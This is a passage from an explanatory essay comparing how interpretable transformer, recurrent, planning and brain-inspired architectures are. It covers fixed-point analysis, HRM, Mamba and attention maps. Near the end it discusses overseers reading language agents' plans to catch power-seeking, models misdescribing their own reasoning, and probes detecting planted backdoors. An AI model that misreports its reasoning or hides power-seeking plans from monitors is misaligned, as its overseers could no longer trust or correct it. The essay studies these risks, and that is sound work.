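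Known anatomy might narrow the search further, since a design based on the brain would have identifiable regions for functions such as vision and memory. How much this helps depends on whether the cortex learns from scratch, which neuroscientists disagree about. If it does, researchers could use anatomy to find where visual information arrives, but not to predict which units will come to represent a snake. Many evolutionary psychologists think the cortex has innate modules instead. If they are right, and engineers copied those modules, researchers might find similar contents in the same place in every system.

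### Explanations that go out of date

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes gives four reasons not to rely on interpretability to make a brain-like system safe. Some of its knowledge might be hard to put into words, like the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. Even if researchers could explain any single entry in its world model with careful work, there would be millions of entries. The system would also keep learning, so researchers might have to pause it repeatedly for new analysis. And a developer that kept pausing could lose to a competitor that didn't.

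Size and hard-to-describe knowledge are already problems with language models, so continual learning would be a larger change. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so a dictionary of features remains valid for every conversation with that version. New information in a conversation changes only the activations. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to update its world model in the same way throughout its life, with no separate training and use phases.

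A little geometry shows what this could do to a probe. Suppose the probe reads a concept along one direction, and later learning rotates the concept's direction by an angle φ. If the activations are otherwise the same, the probe's signal is

new signal = old signal × cos φ

Rotating a concept's direction by 60 degrees halves the monitor's signal, and rotating it by 90 degrees removes the signal, although the system may represent the concept as clearly as before. People could mistake the loss of signal for good news.

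A brain-like system might change quickly. Byrnes estimates that a person consults and edits their world model about five times a second, which would come to 432,000 edits in a day of continuous running. Most would presumably be tiny, and nobody knows how quickly they would make an explanation of the system wrong. Software could retest old probes on a fixed set of examples and retrain any that had become inaccurate. Taufeeque and colleagues' automatic labelling of new Sokoban networks suggests that this could work for known concepts. It would not help with concepts the system had formed since the last check, because nobody would have labels for them.

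Byrnes calls it "a red herring" to ask whether a brain-like world model would be easier to read than a language model's, because all four problems would need to be solved either way. That is reasonable if the question is whether interpretability is enough to make the system safe, but the difference would still matter to a developer choosing between the two designs. Byrnes supports interpretability research as one part of a safety plan.

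### Fixed points and fading memories

The brain is a recurrent network, and neuroscientists have a standard method for studying artificial recurrent networks, called fixed-point analysis. David Sussillo and Omri Barak described it in *Opening the black box* (2013). Researchers look for states that the network's update leaves almost unchanged, rather than asking what each unit represents.

The researcher holds the input x constant and searches for states h that make

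q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

as small as possible, where F is the network's update. If q is zero, the network stays where it is, and h is a fixed point. If q is merely small, h is a slow point, which the network leaves only gradually. The search starts from many states that the network visits while doing its task, since it may have several such points.

The next step is to see what happens close to a fixed point h*. For a small displacement δ,

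F(h* + δ, x) ≈ h* + Jδ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F at h*. This linear approximation is much easier to study than the full network. J has certain directions, its eigenvectors, along which each step simply multiplies the displacement by a number λ, the eigenvalue. After t steps the displacement is λ^t times its original size, so for λ between 0 and 1 it halves in

ln 0.5 / ln λ steps

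A memory stored along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99 halves in about 69 steps, while one stored along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves in a single step. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 preserves the memory indefinitely, and one above 1 makes small differences grow. The eigenvalues therefore show how long the network can remember something, even if nobody knows what individual units do.

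Sussillo and Barak applied the method to three trained networks. One was a memory device that stored the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. Another produced sine waves at a frequency set by its input, and the third averaged its two most recent inputs. In each case they could infer the mechanism from the fixed and slow points and the linear behaviour around them. The memory device, for example, had a separate stable fixed point for each of the eight possible combinations of signs.

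In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classified written reviews as positive or negative. The fixed points lay approximately along a line, although the networks could in principle have used complicated, high-dimensional computations. Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions along the line, so its position is a running total of the evidence. Neuroscientists call this a line attractor because the state returns to the line when pushed off it, but doesn't slide back when pushed along it.

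Along the line, the important eigenvalue should be very close to 1. The first word of a 200-word review would keep only about 13 per cent of its influence by the end if the eigenvalue were 0.99, but about 82 per cent if it were 0.999. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) found an eigenvalue close to 1 in a network trained on an artificial version of the task, where "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" affected the next four. It also found separate, faster-fading directions for these two effects, so the method explained some of how the network handled grammar as well as how it kept a running total.

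These explanations of trained networks are unusually complete and don't depend on transformers, but they do depend on the task being simple. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the fixed points for a task with N categories form a shape with N − 1 dimensions. Two categories need a line, three need a triangle and 20 need a 19-dimensional shape, which nobody can picture. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), notes that states with hundreds of units make a standard analysis difficult. The method succeeds when the task confines the network's state to a few dimensions. An agent that must track people, places and unfinished plans might use far more.

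The basic method also holds the input constant, while an agent in the world gets new input at every moment. In Qwen3.5's recurrent layers, for example, the rate of forgetting differs from word to word. Continual learning changes F itself, so the fixed points and their eigenvalues could move between analyses, although it might be possible to track slow changes.

### Complete wiring diagrams

The builders of a brain-like AI would have a complete record of every unit and connection, which neuroscientists lack. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether that kind of access is enough to understand a system. Many neuroscientists believed that larger datasets and better analysis would lead to fundamental insights into the brain, but nobody could check such insights against a known answer. Engineers do know how a classic microprocessor works at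 every level, from individual transistors to the flow of a program.

The researchers simulated the chip running early video games, including Donkey Kong, and applied popular neuroscience methods to it. In one test they disabled transistors one at a time and found that some were necessary for one game but not for the others. Each of these transistors plays a small part in a general operation, such as addition, that the one game happened to need, but a neuroscientist could wrongly conclude from the test that the transistor is specific to that game. The analyses found real structure in the data but did not show how the chip organises its computation.

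Removing components can also hide a mechanism, as it did in Qwen3.5 when later layers made up for the loss. But the chip is a harsh test for interpretability research as a whole. The chip study applied general-purpose analyses, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues guessed what algorithm their Sokoban agent used and then built levels to test that guess. A microprocessor also runs whatever program it is given, so much of the explanation for a game's behaviour is in the software rather than the transistors.

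Research on fruit flies is more encouraging. Researchers have mapped the wiring of the fly's brain, called its connectome, and built working models from it. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the connections among 64 types of cell involved in seeing motion. The map does not show how strongly each neuron responds, so they trained those unknown values until the network could detect motion. The network's predictions for individual cell types agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

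In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the whole fruit fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, using the connections between neurons and the chemical signals each one sends. They did not train the model on a task. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and help start feeding, and experiments on real flies supported many of the predictions.

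So researchers can learn a lot from a wiring diagram if they also know what a circuit is for, or at least where its signals enter and leave. An AI's developers would start with more information than the fly researchers had, because they would know the strength of every connection. But both successes involve circuits whose layout is largely the same from one fly to the next, so knowledge about a cell type carries over between animals. Byrnes compares the cortex to a different part of the fly's brain, the mushroom body, which he thinks learns from scratch. Researchers should learn least from a wiring diagram there about what a particular neuron has come to represent. Predicting which neurons will be active also doesn't explain the algorithm they carry out.

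### A brain-inspired model under test

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues published in June 2025, shows that a brain-inspired diagram may reveal little about a trained network. This small puzzle-solving model has 27 million parameters, and its designers took the idea of fast and slow processing from the brain. It has no drives or steering system, so it tests only a small part of what Byrnes describes.

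*Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) sets out the design. A low-level module L updates its state at every step, while a high-level module H keeps its state fixed until the end of a cycle:

z_L ← F_L(z_L, z_H, x), at every step

z_H ← F_H(z_H, z_L), once per cycle

With two cycles of three steps each, for example, the low-level module (L) would update its state six times and the high-level module (H) twice. One possible interpretation is that H plans and L carries out the details, though this may be wrong. Both modules are transformers, so the model is also related to looped transformers.

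The model's headline result was 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids, after training on only 1,000 tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the model on hidden puzzles and then removed or replaced parts of it. The model scored 32 per cent on the hidden set and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*.

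The two-level structure mattered very little, since a transformer of similar size performed almost as well in its place. Much more of the performance came from an outer loop, little discussed in the original paper, that runs the model repeatedly to refine its answer. The loop helped most during training. ARC Prize also found that the model gained little from practice on other tasks and mostly memorised solutions to the specific tasks used in the evaluation. Training on altered copies of each puzzle was essential, but 300 copies were enough, compared with the 1,000 used in the paper.

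Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached a similar conclusion on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-2. Recurrent models did better than models that answered in one pass, but a recurrent transformer with a single state was about as good as HRM with two. When they intervened on the high-level and low-level states, they found that how much each affected the answer varied with the task the model had trained on and the stage of its reasoning. A researcher who assumed from the diagram that the high-level state always did the planning could therefore have been wrong about a particular trained model. This is a reason to be cautious about the argument from known anatomy, at least where designers name a module for what they hope it will learn.

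Fixed-point analysis was more informative. HRM's training method assumes that both states have settled at a fixed point before the model learns from its answer. *Less is More* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees this, and that the low-level state is still far from settled at that point. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the model has several fixed points, some of which correspond to wrong solutions. The model tends to stay at the first one it reaches, usually the one closest to its starting state, which the paper describes as guessing.

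That explains a kind of failure that can't be seen in the architecture diagram or the accuracy score, and the researchers used this explanation to improve the model considerably. The evidence comes from qualitative experiments on one small network trained on puzzles with definite answers. Researchers could still find the states where a system with open-ended goals settles, but they would have a harder time deciding which of those states were mistakes.

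## Is the transformer's lead due to its architecture or to the effort spent on it?

The lead is probably due to both, and nobody has separated their effects well. The transformer's architecture makes some information easier to locate. In the best-controlled comparison, this saved researchers a round of experiments but did not determine whether they succeeded. Researchers have also studied transformers far more than other designs. Even so, the deepest explanation described so far is of a small recurrent agent.

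### Which comparisons are fair

| System | Architecture | Training signal | Planning component | Parameters | Known ground truth | Depth of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transformer | Text, then further training | None | Unpublished | Rare | Tested graphs for some prompts |
| Mamba-130M | State-space model | Text | None | 130 million | Repeated names | Induction circuit located |
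| Qwen3.5 9B | Recurrent and attention layers | Text, then further training | None | 9 billion | Entries in a made-up dictionary | One lookup traced through recurrent states |
| Path-following model | Looped transformer | Correct final node | None | Up to 26 million | Every node on the path | Steps readable, partly confirmed by patching |
| Othello-GPT | Transformer | Next move in random games | None | Small | Board | Board readable and editable |
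| AlphaZero | Convolutional network | Self-play | Tree search | 20 layers | Board, Stockfish's scores | Concepts readable, their use untested |
| Leela | Transformer | Results of earlier searches | Tree search, off during the tests | About 109 million | Board, best lines | Look-ahead confirmed, algorithm unknown |
| DRC(3,3), Sokoban | Recurrent convolutional network | Reward | None | 1.29 million | Board, later moves | Planning traced to the weights |
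| MuZero | Separate encoder, transition and prediction networks | Reward, value, search results | Tree search | Varies | Rules of the game | Predictions checked, networks mostly unexplained |
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent world model and policy | Images, reward | World model that trains the policy | Varies | Simulator's state | Memory circuits isolated, not explained |
| HRM | Two recurrent modules made of transformers | Puzzle solutions | None | 27 million | Correct solutions | Fixed points explain some errors |

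Most pairs of rows in the table differ in several columns at once. Claude and the Sokoban agent differ in all but one, so we can learn almost nothing about architecture by comparing them. Claude and Leela are both transformers, so architecture cannot explain why researchers know different things about them. AlphaZero and Leela play the same game and learned from similar searches, but researchers mainly probed AlphaZero and patched Leela. That difference in method may be why they can explain Leela better.

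A few comparisons come closer to isolating architecture. Wang and colleagues compared Mamba and Pythia models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, but with different numbers of layers. The looped path-following model and its ordinary counterpart had the same task and depth of computation but different numbers of weights. Taufeeque and colleagues could read future box pushes about equally well from Sokoban agents with and without recurrence. No study swaps a transformer for a planning agent while keeping everything else fixed, so the rows for MuZero and DreamerV3 cannot show whether planning itself makes a system harder to interpret.

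Size and known ground truth seem to affect how easy a system is to interpret at least as much as architecture does. The Sokoban agent has about one-eightieth of Leela's parameters, and its state is laid out like the board. But this evidence comes from only eleven systems, which researchers often chose because they looked tractable.

### One tool on seven architectures

The fairest test comes from Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models of seven architectures on the same data, with nearly the same surrounding structure (Mamba had no MLPs). Each model read 32 pairs of symbols, then saw the first symbol of one pair again and had to recall its partner. In a shorter example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is "3".

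The researchers replaced the relevant key (here the first "C") with another symbol, which removed the information needed to answer. They then restored the original vector at one position, just before the second layer, to see where the model kept the association. The table gives the average probability (%) of the right answer for the largest version of three of the models.

| Model | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at the value ("3") | Restored at the query (last "C") |
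|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 4.8 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

The transformer stored the key at the value's position, where a researcher would naturally look. Based, which combines short convolutions with a linear form of attention that needs less compute, did the same. Mamba showed no trace of the association there and seemed to retrieve the answer in a single step at the query.

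A second round of experiments, inside Mamba's layers, showed that Mamba also forms the association. Its short convolution moves the key along the text, and the recurrent state then does the retrieval. Mamba failed to learn the task at all without the convolution. The convolution brought the key to the value's own position in only one trained Mamba, which fits the one-token delay that Wang and colleagues found in a Mamba trained on text.

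The same kind of intervention therefore worked on both architectures, but Mamba required more effort. That difference depended on the task, because on a harder version, where a key and its value need not be adjacent, a Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's. These are tiny models with artificial tasks, so the extra effort could be much greater, or smaller, in a large language model.

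### What the transformer's layout provides

Arora and colleagues' result supports the most common structural argument, that token positions give information an address. But the Sokoban agent's recurrent state also has addresses, which are easier to use because the meaning of a square never changes.

A second argument is that attention shows the routes information could take. If a head gives a token a weight of zero, it copies nothing from that token, which rules out one direct route. Large weights are less informative because a head outputs a weighted sum of values. If two tokens both supply the value 2, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

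This happens in trained models too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that gave identical predictions. That year, Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused catastrophic failures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises Wiegreffe and Pinter's milder view that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one.

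Depth adds another problem. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), attention becomes more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular words. A method called attention rollout addresses this by combining the attention matrices A_ℓ of all the layers:

rollout = Π_ℓ (A_ℓ + I) / 2

The identity matrix I represents what the residual stream carries forward unchanged. Suppose the second word of a text gives 0.6 of its attention to the first word and 0.4 to itself, in each of two layers. The first word's share is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. The formula leaves out the MLPs and the values that attention copies, so the result still shows only possible routes.

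Researchers can draw a similar map for some recurrent layers. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Ali and colleagues (2024) that Mamba implicitly attends to earlier tokens. The algebra is easiest for a simple matrix state, S_t = a_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ, read with a query q_t. Expanding the output gives

o_t = Σ_{j≤t} (a_{j+1} × … × a_t)(k_j · q_t) v_j

The number multiplying v_j acts as an attention weight, though it can be negative. Like the transformer's map, the recurrent model's map shows what each token could contribute but not whether the contribution mattered.

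The third structural advantage, that layer outputs add up, is the least specific to transformers, since Mamba and AlphaZero's network share it. A component's share of the total can also mislead, because a small share does not imply a small effect, as Gurnee and colleagues found for the readable part of a concept's vector. *InTraVisTo* (2025), a visualisation tool, works backwards through a transformer and divides the flow of information among its components. In one example it assigns an MLP 1.7 per cent, slightly below average, but the MLP's effect could still be large.

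What researchers learn about one transformer may also apply less well to another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. The models scored 0.875 in the layers before they settled on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper concludes that findings about how models process their input should carry over from one model to another, but findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't.

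It also found that intervening on the most influential head changed 43 to 63 per cent of answers in models with ordinary multi-head attention, but only 20 per cent in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values. Most published findings come from models with multi-head attention, while developers increasingly use grouped-query attention. Mixture-of-experts models, which can have 256 or more small MLPs in a layer, also give researchers many more possible paths to search.

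### Where the research effort goes

Transformers may be better understood because more people have studied them, with better software and on easier tasks, rather than because of their architecture. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformer language models. One early model, BERT, accounted for 30 per cent of the results, and four models accounted for 62 per cent. The researchers attribute BERT's share partly to its early availability. Most studies examined topics such as agreement and word order, which are relatively easy to study with existing tools, especially in English.

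This is good evidence that convenience shapes the research, but it doesn't show how effort is divided between architectures, because the review excluded recurrent networks. No survey seems to have measured that division. Sawant and Krejčí also prioritized modern transformers when choosing studies for their review, so its balance partly reflects that choice.

A large number of papers has not guaranteed deep explanations. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19 per cent of the studies they reviewed used interventions, and they conclude that knowledge of the detailed mechanisms behind syntax remains limited. If effort explains the transformer's lead, a few intensive projects may have contributed more to it than the hundreds of others.

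Software can also add work that is easy to overlook. Arora and colleagues trained Mamba with a fast implementation, but had to load its weights into a plainer one to intervene inside its layers. Others can avoid this inconvenience once someone has written the code. By contrast, Young's dictionary for recurrent states stopped working on a larger model, and nobody knows whether more effort would fix it.

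Barez and colleagues describe the field's aims as largely independent of architecture, while its methods come mostly from work on transformers. They suggest that convolutional networks might have more modular circuits because each unit reads only a small neighbourhood, which fits the Sokoban results. Diffusion language models would require larger changes to the methods, because many current studies measure behaviour by the next word, but these models fill in several positions at once and refine them repeatedly. Barez and colleagues think some findings may reflect general properties of neural networks, but leave open which ones.

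Studies of Mamba disagree on how much carries over from transformers. Wang and colleagues found that more than 30 per cent of the features in Pythia, a transformer, had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Sunku Mohan and colleagues report that only 5 per cent of features transfer between Mamba and a transformer. They measured high similarity in activation (0.78) but much lower similarity in function (0.23). The two results are compatible if many features are active on the same words but do different things. In that case, a transformer feature's label might still fit the matching Mamba feature, but an explanation of its effects would not.

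### Should interpretability count in favour of a design?

Some people prefer one kind of AI partly because it is easier to understand, but mostly they mean that it produces text they can read. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour language agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as written sentences. An overseer can read a plan before the agent acts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that such agents "may not make much progress on problems of mechanistic interpretability", since a neural network still writes the plan.

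They illustrate the benefit with an estimate by Joe Carlsmith of the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The third factor is the probability that an AI system's attempts to gain power grow until they permanently disempower humanity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would reduce it to 0.04, because people could detect such plans and disable the agent. That change alone would cut the total to about 1 per cent, and their other adjustments would bring it down to 0.05 per cent. They offer these numbers only as an illustration.

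Their argument depends on the written plan controlling what the agent does. They defend this by saying that the underlying model does not know its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. That was more plausible for the agents they described, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, than it is now that developers train models to act as agents. A model can also misdescribe its own reasoning without a motive to mislead, as Claude did when it explained how it did addition.

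In a related argument, Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues that, at a given level of capability, it is safer to rely on agents built from human-comprehensible steps than on larger models. Such agents can use weaker models, and people can check or change what the system is doing at more points. He would still hesitate to speed up their development deliberately, because success would attract investment and leave less time to prepare. One commenter on the post doubted that the field would take this approach and expected more end-to-end reinforcement learning.

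*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* asks laboratories to stick to language modelling and not use open-ended reinforcement learning to make models more capable. Its main reason is that a model trained to imitate people is under little pressure to surpass them. This argument concerns the training signal rather than the architecture, so it would also count against a transformer trained mainly on reward.

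It is harder to find a clear advocate of the narrower view that developers should keep the transformer because its internals are better understood, though someone may well have argued for it. Korbak and colleagues come close in their advice to developers, but they want to preserve written reasoning rather than attention heads.

Others think there is little advantage to preserve. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) expects systems that act through text to be about as hard to interpret as those that act physically, although text-based systems may be better at explaining themselves if they have an incentive to do so truthfully. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), are sceptical of mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They do not compare architectures, but if they are right, a lead in this area is worth little. Byrnes considers the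 comparison irrelevant to brain-like systems.

The best reply is that incomplete understanding can still be useful; for example, simple probes have detected a planted backdoor. But probes also worked on the recurrent models that Paulo and colleagues studied, so a developer could change architecture and keep that benefit.

A different response is to develop methods that work on any architecture. StefanHex argues in *Why I'm not too worried about architecture-dependent mech interp methods* that this is desirable but not essential, because the hardest step is to understand a first system that produces advanced language, and the second should be much easier. Wang and colleagues' work on Mamba offers some support, since they knew from the transformer's induction circuit what to look for.

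People who replied to the post gave two reasons to place more value on methods that don't depend on the architecture. A method that works on several architectures is more likely to have found the learned algorithm than a quirk of one implementation. And if language models do not lead to artificial general intelligence, methods specific to them may explain only weaker systems.

Another reply is that people might need only one interpretable model at each level of capability, provided that they can make a good enough case for using it. This is the most direct argument for letting interpretability decide between designs. For it to work, a model would have to be understood well enough to trust and capable enough to compete, and developers would have to choose it over less interpretable rivals. Researchers do not yet understand any large transformer well enough to trust it, because they can explain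 only a small part of what it does.
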